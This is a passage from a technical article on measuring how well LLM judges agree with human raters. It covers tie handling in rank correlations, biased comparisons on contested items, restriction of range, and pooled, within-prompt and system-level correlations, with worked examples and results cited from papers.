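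Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 averaged at least 5 on the three disputed answers, much closer to the lenient examiners than to the strict one. Another three averaged between 4.5 and 4.8. Only GPT-5.4 Nano scored close to the strict examiner, giving 0.5, 1 and 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a judge for its agreement with the whole panel favors the majority reading, because a judge that scored like the strict examiner would usually agree less with the panel.

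The evidence is limited because it comes from three answers with the same omission and one strict examiner. The 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. A study with more examiners could show whether the strict reading is common or one person's habit. Still, the LLM judges' alpha of 0.77 doesn't show which reading is right, and the remedy is to decide how much the omission should lower the score and write that into the rules.

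### When more than one score is reasonable

Sometimes a person would accept more than one score for a response. If the instructions allow only one, judges who accept the same scores can pick different ones and seem to disagree.

Suppose people label 100 chatbot replies as toxic or not toxic. Seventy are clear cases. The other 30 are borderline, so either label is reasonable, and people happen to label them all as not toxic. One LLM judge gets every clear case right but labels the borderline replies as toxic. A second judge gets seven clear cases wrong but labels the borderline replies as people do. The first judge matches the human labels 70% of the time and the second 93%, although only the second gave unreasonable labels.

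*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking each rater for a "response set" of every label they consider reasonable. In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial LLMs, judges chosen by the usual method, with one label per rater, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The typical loss may be much smaller.

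An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows how the best judge can depend on labels that nobody collected. It used online comments that people had rated for toxicity, with one category combining "not toxic" and "hard to say". Some people who chose that category might also have accepted "toxic", but the data don't show how many. Guerdan and colleagues therefore compared five judges, all old models by now, under several assumptions about that number.

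Claude 3.5 Sonnet best matched the most common human label under every assumption. If no more than 20% of those raters would also have accepted "toxic", it was also the best judge for deciding which comments to filter. At 30%, it agreed with people on whether to filter only 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. The match rate did not reflect this difference because it was calculated only from the labels people had been forced to choose.

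Collecting full response sets takes more work, but there is an easier partial remedy. In simulations for the earlier version, one rating per response was as useful for choosing a judge as three when raters could say that both answers were reasonable. On a coarse scale, an evaluator could let people mark a response as "3 or 4" and count either score from a judge as reasonable. The evaluator would then need to report how often people used such ranges, since wider ranges are easier to match.

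### Why contested responses make judges look better than people

Evaluators often want to know whether an LLM judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The comparison is biased if they test only the responses that people find hardest to score.

Suppose every response deserves a 3, and each human rater gives it a 2, 3 or 4 at random. We select the responses that one rater scored 2 and another scored 4, so these two raters differ by two levels. A third rater, who also scores at random, is on average only one level away from each of them. The third rater seems to agree with the first two twice as well as they agree with each other, but only because we selected the responses using the first two raters' scores and not the third's. An LLM judge used as the third rater would get the same advantage.

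*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in existing studies of LLM judges. In one study, three people had scored each of 1,163 code summaries from 1 to 5. On the summaries where all three adequacy scores differed, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with their median was 0.43 higher than the human raters' alpha, for both Java and Python. The paper then put each human rater in the judge's place and used the other two to pick out contested summaries. This human "judge" also seemed better than the human raters, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on those same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

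Pooling human scores causes another bias. The median of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's score, so it is easier to agree with. Comparing the judge with the median but people with each other therefore favors the judge. A fair test compares each person with the median of the others.

Both biases appeared in another benchmark, where six people scored how well 400 descriptions of code changes explained the reason for the change. On the 200 descriptions with the widest disagreement, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the human median, while people had an alpha of 0.40 with each other. But when He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, the alpha for people rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not significant. When they used three of the people to pick the most disputed descriptions and the other three to test GPT-4, the lead fell to 0.03.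 GPT-4 still had a small but significant lead of 0.07 when they compared it with individual people instead of a median.

Across all responses, contested or not, the best judge from each original study agreed with the human median less than a typical person did. This held in all nine comparisons across three benchmarks, though the gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 and was not significant for code readability. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better than the older judges, but they used the original studies' prompts and might have done better with prompts written for them.

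Testing judges only on responses where people agree perfectly has the opposite problem, because human agreement is then 1 by definition and any judge that misses a score looks worse than people. Scores can also be very similar across these responses, which makes alpha unstable. On the 85 descriptions to which all six people gave the same score, Claude Opus 4.8 had an alpha of −0.03, compared with 0.56 on the 200 most contested ones. He et al. attribute such low figures to the uneven spread of the scores. For responses like these, the match rate and mean gap should appear beside alpha.

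## How rank correlations treat ties, shifts and narrow ranges

A rank correlation measures how similarly two judges order the same responses. It ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Coarse scales complicate it because they produce ties, and tied responses have no order. The common formulas treat ties so differently that the choice of formula can change which of two scales appears better.

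### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, in which tied responses share the average of the ranks they take up. In the example of ten responses, counting from the lowest score, Judge A's four 4s take up ranks 5 to 8, so each gets a rank of 6.5. The formula is

rho = covariance of the two sets of ranks / (standard deviation of one set × standard deviation of the other)

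For Judges A and B, this is 3.625 / (2.77 × 2.81) = 0.47.

Many textbooks give a shortcut based on the differences between the two ranks of each response:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

*LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, gives both formulas and notes that they are equivalent only when there are no ties. For A and B, the shortcut gives 0.50 instead of 0.47. The error can be much larger. If one judge gives every response the same score and the other has no ties, the shortcut gives exactly 0.5, as the astronomy paper *Large-scale correlations between QSOs and IRAS galaxies* shows. The true correlation is then undefined because one standard deviation is 0.

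Even with the right formula, ties limit how high rho can go, much as rounding limits an ordinary correlation. If people rank many responses without ties and a pass/fail judge passes exactly the top half, its rho is only 0.87. If it passes the top 90%, its rho is 0.52. Ties also make rho unstable in small samples. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of Russian-language models, calculates rho for whole task types rather than single criteria, partly because its scale of 0, 1 and 2 would leave too many tied ranks.

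### Counting pairs

The other common measures are based on pairs of responses. A pair is concordant if both judges rate the same response higher and discordant if they rate different ones higher. The ten responses form 45 pairs. Judges A and B have 26 concordant pairs and 7 discordant ones. A alone ties another 6, B alone ties 4, and both judges tie the remaining 2.

| Measure | Formula | A and B | A and B without the ninth response | A and C |
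|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau-a | (concordant − discordant) / all pairs | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Kendall's tau-b | (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs untied by one judge × pairs untied by the other) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant) | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Somers' D | (concordant − discordant) / pairs untied by the reference | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1 |
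| Tie-crediting accuracy | (concordant + tied by both) / all pairs | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Spearman's rho | correlation of averaged ranks | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1 |

The first four measures have the same numerator, which is 26 − 7 = 19 for A and B. They differ only in which pairs they count in the denominator.

Tau-a counts every pair, so a tie adds nothing to the numerator but still adds to the denominator. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) explains that this gives the average result of breaking the ties at random. But tau-a cannot reach 1 if there are any ties. Judge A ties 8 of the 45 pairs, so its tau-a with itself is only 37/45 = 0.82.

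Tau-b corrects for this by leaving some of the tied pairs out of its denominator. A ties 8 pairs and B ties 6, so the denominator is √(37 × 39) = 38.0 and tau-b is 0.50. Tau-b can reach 1 when both judges tie the same pairs, but *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) points out that its value has no easy interpretation in words. Gamma is easier to explain. It is the proportion of pairs on which the judges agree minus the proportion on which they disagree, counting only the 33 pairs that both judges separate.

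Somers' D treats one set of scores as the reference and counts only the pairs that the reference separates. The table uses Judge B as the reference for the first two columns and Judge C for the last. With A as the reference instead, the first value would be 19/37 = 0.51. Somers' D is also easy to convert into an accuracy:

accuracy with half credit for the judge's ties = (1 + Somers' D) / 2

With B as the reference, A's accuracy is 74%. Of the 39 pairs that B does not tie, A orders 26 correctly and ties 6, and each tie counts as half correct.

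All seven discordant pairs include the ninth response, which A scored 5 and B scored 1. Removing it raises tau-b from 0.50 to 0.87, or from moderate to strong agreement. One response has this much effect because there are only ten, so each appears in 9 of the 45 pairs. Among a thousand responses, a single disagreement like this would barely change tau-b.

### Severity does not affect the ranks

Judge C is always one level harsher than Judge A, so they never give the same score, but their rho is 1 and every other measure in the table is as high as A's ties allow. These values would be the same if C were harsher only on good responses, as long as it kept all the responses in the same order with the same ties.

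*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared the scores of two small, old models with human ratings. Llama 3 8B had a rho of 0.26 and Qwen2.5 7B a rho of 0.30, so they seem about equally poor by rank correlation. But Llama's scores were 23.0 points too high on average, and Qwen's were only 9.5 points too high. This upward shift probably accounts for most of Llama's average absolute gap of 27.7 points from the human scores. An evaluator could remove the shift by subtracting a constant, but the weak correlation is harder to fix.

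*Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 36 of 54 LLM judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. It then used Cohen's kappa to check whether those 36 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and only 27 did. Because a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, recommends interpreting the two kinds of measure separately. Reports should therefore give the difference between the judges' average scores alongside a rank correlation, especially if the scores will decide whether responses pass.

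### Why tau-b can favor a coarse scale

One factor in tau-b's denominator counts only the pairs that the judge does not tie. A coarser scale creates more ties, which makes the denominator smaller. If the judge was ordering the newly tied pairs only slightly better than chance, the numerator hardly changes and tau-b goes up.

Suppose people rank some responses without ties, and a judge using a fine scale orders 70 of the 100 pairs correctly and 30 wrongly. Its tau-a and tau-b are both 0.40. On a coarser scale, the judge ties 30 of the pairs it had ordered correctly and 20 of those it had ordered wrongly, leaving 40 correct and 10 wrong. Tau-a drops to 0.30, but tau-b rises to 30 / √(50 × 100) ≈ 0.42. Someone who used the coarser scores to choose the better of two responses, tossing a coin for ties, would be right 65% of the time instead of 70%.

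Tau-b isn't always higher on the coarser scale. If the judge had ordered all 100 pairs correctly, tying half of them would lower tau-b from 1 to 0.71. In general, if a judge had no ties and a coarser scale ties half its pairs, tau-b rises only if the numerator stays above 71% of its original value.

Gondara and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which the true order of three responses is a, b, c and a pass/fail judge accepts a and b but rejects c. Two pairs are concordant and the judge ties the third, so tau-a is 2/3 = 0.67 and tau-b is 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82. Despite the high tau-b, someone who uses these verdicts to pick the best response will choose a only half the time.

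The two measures also gave conflicting results in the comparison of scoring formats, which used GPT-4's scores as the reference. The table shows average within-prompt correlations for the three pointwise formats.

| Judge | Measure | Accept or reject | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | tau-b | 0.548 | 0.527 | 0.515 |
| | tau-a | 0.222 | 0.344 | 0.384 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | tau-b | 0.517 | 0.533 | 0.502 |
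| | tau-a | 0.210 | 0.337 | 0.398 |
| Nemotron-30B | tau-b | 0.462 | 0.357 | 0.401 |
| | tau-a | 0.156 | 0.224 | 0.297 |

Accept/reject ranks first of the five formats by tau-b for DeepSeek and Nemotron, and second for Qwen. By tau-a, it ranks last for DeepSeek and Qwen and third for Nemotron, ahead of the two formats that compare responses directly, in which Nemotron showed a strong position bias. Somers' D ranks the pointwise formats in the same order as tau-a. For DeepSeek, it rises from 0.261 with accept/reject to 0.406 with five levels and 0.457 on the 0-to-100 scale.

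DeepSeek's tau-b for accept/reject is about 2.5 times its tau-a, and tau-b's smaller denominator explains only part of this difference. No prompt had more than four responses, so a judge that accepts some and rejects others separates at least half of the pairs. Leaving the judge's tied pairs out of the denominator can then raise the correlation by a factor of at most √2, or about 1.41, and leaving out the reference's ties adds only a little more.

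The rest probably comes from prompts on which the judge accepted every response or rejected every response, which gives a selector no help in choosing among them. Tau-a counts these prompts as zeros, but tau-b is undefined for them because its denominator is 0, so they would drop out of the average. DeepSeek's figures would fit if roughly 40% of prompts had dropped out.

### Giving credit for ties

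In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) described this problem of undefined correlations in machine translation, where researchers test automatic metrics by comparing their scores with human scores. In their data, people had scored 13 to 15 translations of each source sentence. Deutsch and colleagues calculated tau-b for each source sentence and averaged the results.

When a metric gave every translation of a sentence the same score, its tau-b for that sentence was undefined, and its average excluded the sentence. The metric MaTESe averaged 0.281 over 773 sentences, while Metric-X averaged 0.270 over 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X averaged 0.296, higher than MaTESe.

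Deutsch and colleagues also showed how to exploit this. They sorted Metric-X's decimal scores into a few equal-width buckets, which is equivalent to using a coarse scale. Its average tau-b rose by a large margin, although the new scores contained less information. Translations of similar quality, which are hard to order, tended to land in the same bucket, and the hardest sentences dropped out of the average. Evaluators who compare judges or scales by their average correlations within prompts should therefore use the same prompts for each one and report how many had no defined correlation.

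Counting undefined correlations as 0 would keep every prompt, but it would penalize a judge for tying responses that people had also tied. Instead, Deutsch and colleagues proposed tie-crediting accuracy, which is always defined. It is the share of pairs that the judge either orders correctly or correctly ties. They illustrate the difference with six translations and two imaginary metrics:

| | Scores | tau-a | tau-b | gamma | Tie-crediting accuracy |
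|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | | | |
| Metric 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Metric 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Metric 1 makes one mistake, reversing the last two translations. Metric 2 orders those two correctly but gives different scores within all six pairs among the four translations that people tied. Only tie-crediting accuracy scores Metric 1 clearly higher. Gamma gives Metric 2 a perfect score because it ignores those six pairs.

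Tie-crediting accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it can reward a judge for tying too often. In the English–German data, people gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs. A metric that gave every translation the same score would be right on those 53%. Metric-X was right on only 32.5% of pairs, because its decimal scores almost never tied.

To make the comparison fairer, Deutsch and colleagues added tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than some threshold and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. For Metric-X the best threshold was 0.04, which raised its accuracy to 60.5%, the highest of the 18 metrics. The constant metric stayed at 53% and was now last. The best and worst metrics were only about 7 percentage points apart, so an accuracy of 58% means little unless it is reported with the accuracy of tying everything.

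Calibration needs human scores to set the threshold, and the threshold may not suit other data. For English–German, using a threshold from the previous year's data changed accuracy by only about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese–English, the best thresholds for the two years were very different, perhaps because people had tied 23% of pairs in one year and 41% in the next. The ties can also be inconsistent. With a threshold of 1, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 don't tie with each other.

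Later researchers have been more critical. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites 2024 work that found tie calibration unreliable, and avoids the problem by comparing only systems' average scores. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, object that calibrated accuracy treats a tiny difference in quality the same as a large one. They tested the measure by treating two extra rounds of human scores as if they came from metrics. For English–German, it ranked the two rounds only 5th and 8th, although human scores would be expected to agree best with other human scores.

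DiIanni and Deutsch propose taking every pair of translations of the same sentence, calculating the difference between their metric scores and the difference between their human scores, and then calculating the ordinary correlation between the two sets of differences. This measure ranked the two rounds of human scores 1st and 2nd. It still ignores a constant difference in severity, because subtraction removes it, and it is more sensitive to a single extreme score than a rank-based measure is. With only one prompt, it equals the ordinary correlation of the raw scores, which is 0.51 for Judges A and B.

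The 2025 WMT evaluation of translation metrics used the calibrated version of tie-crediting accuracy for scores of individual segments (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) applied it to an LLM judge, on data where 56% of human ratings tied.

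### When a tie deserves credit

Whether a judge should get credit for matching a tie depends on what the tie in the reference scores means. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) distinguishes two cases. If the tied items are equal, two rankings that both tie them agree, and a measure should reward this. If the tie only means that nobody could tell which item was better, the true order is unknown and matching the tie is not evidence of agreement.

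The translation ties are mostly of the first kind. Expert translators had marked the errors in each translation, and three-quarters of the English–German ties were between two translations with no errors. A judge that scores two such translations differently is probably reacting to something irrelevant. But two essays that both get a 3 out of 5 may differ considerably in quality, because the scale has no level between 3 and 4. In the six-item example, Metric 2 could be better if the four zeros come from a scale too coarse to show real differences.

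An evaluator can sometimes tell which kind of tie the reference contains by asking people to compare a sample of the tied responses directly. If people consistently prefer one response, the tie came from the scale and should not earn credit.

The right measure also depends on how the evaluator will use the scores:

| Use | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best response to each prompt | Somers' D or tau-a within prompts, and how often the judge's top choice is the reference's top choice |
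| Recognizing responses that are equally good | Tie-crediting accuracy, next to the accuracy of tying everything |
| Comparing two judges that use the same scale and tie about equally often | Tau-b or rho |
| Checking only the pairs that a judge separates | Gamma, with the share of pairs that it covers |
| Passing or failing single responses | Kappa and the difference in average scores, because no rank correlation shows severity |

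The first row, for choosing responses, follows Gondara and colleagues' advice. Neuroscience researchers reached a similar conclusion about tau-a when comparing models that predict ties. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), tau-a has the advantage of not favoring, on average, a tied prediction over a random ordering of the same items. Tau-a is less useful for comparing results from different datasets, because its maximum depends on how often the reference scores tie.

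### When nearly all responses deserve the same score

Like the ICC and Krippendorff's alpha, a rank correlation can be low even when two judges agree closely, if the responses differ little in quality. Suppose two judges score 100 good responses. Each judge gives 95 of them a 5 and the other five a 4, but no response gets a 4 from both. The judges give the same score to 90 responses and differ by one level on the other ten, yet their tau-b and rho are both −0.05.

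The two judges' gamma is −1, the lowest possible value. Gamma counts only the pairs of responses that neither judge ties. There are 25 such pairs, each combining one of the first judge's 4s with one of the second judge's 4s, and the judges rank every one in opposite order.

If we add ten terrible responses that both judges score 1, tau-b rises to 0.66, although the judges still disagree about which of the good responses are slightly worse. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. Both correlations are correct, but the first reflects the judges' disagreement about small differences among good responses, while the second mainly reflects their ability to tell good responses from terrible ones.

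*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) found a similar pattern. Entity alignment means finding entries in two databases that refer to the same thing. Two people and three LLM judges rated 102 pairs of entries on a 0-to-10 scale, and 50 of the pairs were true matches.

| | Rho between LLM judges and people |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.86 to 0.92 |
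| Non-matches | 0.78 to 0.87 |
| True matches | 0.23 to 0.41 |

People gave all the true matches high scores, averaging 9.8, so there were almost no differences to rank. Claude Opus 4.7's scores differed from the average human score by 0.23 points over all pairs. Even if all of that difference came from the true matches, it would average less than half a point on them.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal mention another possible cause. The judges could see a system's decision about each pair, and this may have influenced their scores. The data can't rule that out, but the two people also agreed less with each other on the true matches (kappa 0.73) than on the non-matches (0.89), which is consistent with the narrow range of scores being a cause.

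Narrow ranges also occur on ordinary rating scales. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge and 16 experts rated advice from 1 to 5, and some of their scores were so close to the maximum that there was little variation to rank. Overall, the judge was still within one point of the experts' average in most cases.

Choosing responses that differ widely raises the correlation. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 of 2,500 samples of model behavior, drawn equally from the low, middle and high thirds of the LLM judges' scores. According to the paper, this wider range raises the agreement figures. For one trait, the correlation between people and judges across the 25 models was 0.78 when the judges' averages came from the same 300 samples, but 0.63 when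 they came from all 2,500. Some of that difference is probably because people and judges scored the same samples in the first case.

Pooling responses to different prompts can widen the range in the same way. DiIanni and Deutsch tested a translation metric that saw only the source sentence, so it gave every translation of that sentence the same score. Its ordinary correlation with human scores across all sentences was still 0.26, 13th out of 26 metrics, because it had learned which sentences are hard to translate. It scored 0 on their measure, which compares only translations of the same sentence.

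## What a high rank correlation shows about a judge

A judge's scores can correlate highly with a reference even if the judge is poor at telling good responses from bad ones. The correlation depends on which items the judge ranked, how much those items differed, and whose scores served as the reference.

### Responses, prompts or systems

A pooled correlation covers all the responses to all the prompts at once. A within-prompt correlation compares only responses to the same prompt, and a system-level correlation compares the average scores of systems. The same scores can give very different results on the three. In this invented example, systems X and Y each answer an easy prompt and a hard one:

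| | X, easy prompt | Y, easy prompt | X, hard prompt | Y, hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The pooled rho is 0.6, and the ordinary correlation is 0.8. But the judge scores the worse response higher on both prompts, so the within-prompt correlation is −1. It also gives Y the higher average, although X is better. The pooled correlations are positive only because the judge gives lower scores on the hard prompt, where the responses are in fact worse.

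### How differences between prompts raise the pooled figure

Landesberg found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Three of the responses came from Llama 3.3 70B, two of them under the same instructions, and the fourth from a larger Llama model. Landesberg used the dataset's reference scores as given, so they are only a proxy for quality.

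Across all 20,000 responses, the ordinary correlation between judge and reference was 0.47. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge tied 66.5% of the pairs within prompts, although its scale had 101 levels. Some of these ties were probably correct, since the responses came from similar models, but the reference tied only 16.1% of pairs.

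To measure what this meant for selection, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible gain the judge's choices recovered:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best responses − average quality of random picks)

The result was 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

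The gap between 0.47 and 0.27 arises because most of the variance in both sets of scores lies between prompts. The pooled correlation is the sum of two parts:

pooled correlation = √(B₁ × B₂) × correlation of prompt averages + √(W₁ × W₂) × within-prompt correlation

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of the judge's and the reference's variance that lie between prompts, and W₁ and W₂ are the shares within prompts. The judge's variance is 74% between prompts and 26% within, and the reference's is 81% between and 19% within. The second part is √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got good responses.

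With these shares, a judge that chose among the four responses at random would still have a pooled correlation of 0.41 if it agreed equally well about the prompts. A judge with a perfect within-prompt correlation would reach only 0.63.

The within-prompt correlation is a much better guide to recovery. If scores and quality are normally distributed within prompts and there are no ties, recovery equals the correlation, because a response's expected quality is its score times the correlation, with both measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average. A judge with a correlation of 0.27 would then recover 27% of the possible gain. The actual figure was 21%, and Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and other departures from these assumptions.

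Landesberg also estimated how rounding affects recovery when the noise stays the same. Rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, but rounding them to five levels lowered it to 40.8%. GPT-5 gave about 20 different values, but it tied so many pairs that its scale may have acted like a much coarser one.

Rescaling judges' scores can raise the pooled correlation without improving selection. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores to fit the reference, using curves that never reversed the order of two scores. The pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery changed by −0.3 percentage points.

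### Easy contrasts make a judge look better

The dataset also had a fifth, deliberately bad response to each prompt. When Landesberg included it, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82. It rose because the responses now varied more in quality (the reverse of restriction of range), and the judge was no better at distinguishing the other four.

Recovery rose too, from 21.0% to 67.2%, because much of the possible gain now came from avoiding the bad response. Among pairs that neither the judge nor the reference tied, the judge chose correctly 98.2% of the time when one response was the bad one and 67.6% of the time when both came from the original four. Evaluators should therefore test a judge on the kind of candidates it will have to choose among, whichever measure they use.

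Two smaller tests by Landesberg also show how the pooled figure depends on the data:

| Responses | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar responses to each of 5,000 prompts | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 32 answers to each of 512 mathematics problems | 0.38 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Four responses from one model to each of 24 prompts | 0.70 | 0.29 | 2% |

In the mathematics test, the reference was whether the answer was correct, and only 30% of its variance was between problems. The pooled correlation therefore had less room to exceed the within-prompt correlation, and the gap was smaller. The third test is closest to ordinary best-of-n selection because all four candidates came from the same model. It had the highest pooled correlation of the three tests and almost no recovery, but 24 prompts are too few for a reliable estimate.

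The pooled correlation is not useless for choosing between judges. Landesberg tested five of them on the same 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

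The pooled correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Five judges are too few to show which correlation generally ranks judges better, but here the pooled correlation was misleading mainly about how good each judge was. It would be most misleading in comparisons between datasets, such as that of 0.70 and 0.38 in the previous table.

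### Judges can order systems well with poor labels

System-level correlations are often much higher than agreement on individual items. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) released a collection of labels in *Judging the Judges*, called LLMJudge, that shows this clearly. The judges rated passages that a search engine might return, rather than free-text responses. Eight teams used language models to rate how relevant each passage was to its query on a scale from 0 to 3, for 4,423 pairs covering 25 queries. They produced 42 sets of labels, all with models that are now old.

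Rahmani and colleagues compared each set with human labels. Agreement on individual passages was low, with Cohen's kappa between 0.06 and 0.29. They also used each set to rank the search systems that had entered a 2023 competition. Kendall's tau between these rankings and the ranking from human labels ranged from 0.83 to 0.95.

| Labels | Average label | Kappa with human labels | Tau for the order of systems |
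|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.90 | | |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on earlier relevance labels | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B, scoring four criteria first | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| FLAN-T5, checking ten questions per query | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

The first two sets of labels order the systems almost equally well, although the average of one is nearly three times that of the other. The GPT-4o labels in the third row have the highest kappa of all 42 sets, but 24 other sets order the systems better. Three of those 24, from a team that used Llama 3 8B, don't include the top label.

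Two likely reasons are that a judge equally harsh on every system leaves their order unchanged, and that unsystematic errors on individual passages largely cancel in an average. Some of the search systems may also have been much better than others. As with the deliberately bad responses, large differences make a high correlation easier to reach. The collection's overall tau doesn't show how well the labels ordered the best systems.

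A judge that ranks existing systems well may also stop doing so once developers know how it works. Rahmani and colleagues describe an experiment by Clarke and Dietz, who built a search system using the same method that produced a competition's automatic labels. The system consistently scored higher with those labels than with human ones. A developer who uses the judge's model to improve a system could inflate its scores in the same way without meaning to.

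### When comparing systems is the goal

Landesberg accepts that a judge's weakness at choosing between responses to the same prompt need not matter to someone who only wants to compare systems. Suppose System X's responses are better than Y's, and the judge scores them 0.018 higher on average on a scale from 0 to 1. If the difference is normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the judge prefers X's response on about 57% of prompts. Over 5,000 prompts, however, the standard error of the average difference is 0.1/√5000 = 0.0014, so the judge will almost certainly rank X above Y.

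This reply supports system-level correlation much better than pooled correlation, although Landesberg says that overall agreement is often appropriate for comparing systems. If every system answers the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers all their averages equally and doesn't change their order. Agreement about which prompts are hard can therefore raise the pooled correlation without helping to compare systems, as in the example of X and Y. Such agreement is useful for other purposes, like finding the prompts on which every system does badly.

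The averaging argument still fails if the judge favors one system's style, because more prompts don't remove that error. A system-level correlation can reveal such a preference, but only if the systems tested differ in that style.

### How much ten systems can show

A correlation over a few systems is very uncertain, even if each system's average rests on thousands of prompts. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to

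z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about √(1.06 / (n − 3)) when r is Spearman's rho and n is the number of systems. For a correlation of 0.8 over ten systems, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.39. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.34 to 1.86, which converts back to correlations from 0.32 to 0.95.

| Number of systems | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
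| 5 | −0.32 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.32 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.71 to 0.86 |

A second judge with a correlation of 0.9 over ten systems would have an interval from 0.61 to 0.98, which overlaps most of the first judge's interval. Ten systems will rarely be enough to tell which of two such judges is better.

These intervals treat the systems as a random sample from a larger group of similar ones. Ten versions of the same model would tell us less about other systems than ten unrelated models would. If the evaluator cares only about the ten systems tested, the more relevant question is whether their order would change with different prompts. The evaluator can estimate this by resampling the prompts many times and ranking the systems again each time.

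Many published rankings are uncertain in this second sense. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) ranked 39 models on tasks for the German public sector, using LLM judges and other measures. For question answering, the 95% intervals overlapped in 36 of the 38 pairs of adjacent models, and the top model's interval overlapped with those of 15 others. Requiring intervals not to overlap is a strict test, since a direct comparison on the same questions can separate two models whose intervals overlap. Still, if two judges order the top model and those 15 others differently, the choice of questions may be the only reason.

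### When judges agree on the order but not the scores

Rank correlations can also be high when judges agree only modestly on the scores. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tested how well AI systems could predict a person's reactions. A model read about half of an author's autobiography, in various forms, and predicted how the author would respond to situations from the other half. Five LLM judges, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, scored the predictions from 1 to 5 against what the author had written.

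Spearman's rho between pairs of judges ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, but Krippendorff's alpha for all five judges was only 0.66. As with Judges A and C in the example of ten responses, this pattern suggests that the judges mostly agreed about the order but differed in severity or in how widely they spread their scores. The responses also ranged from refusals to close matches. Gulaya reports that the judges agreed most at the two ends of the scale and least in the middle.

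Gulaya's own code gave an alpha of 0.659 and a standard package gave 0.668, because they weight missing scores differently. The two values fall on either side of 0.667, a common minimum for tentative conclusions, but the difference between them doesn't justify any conclusion.

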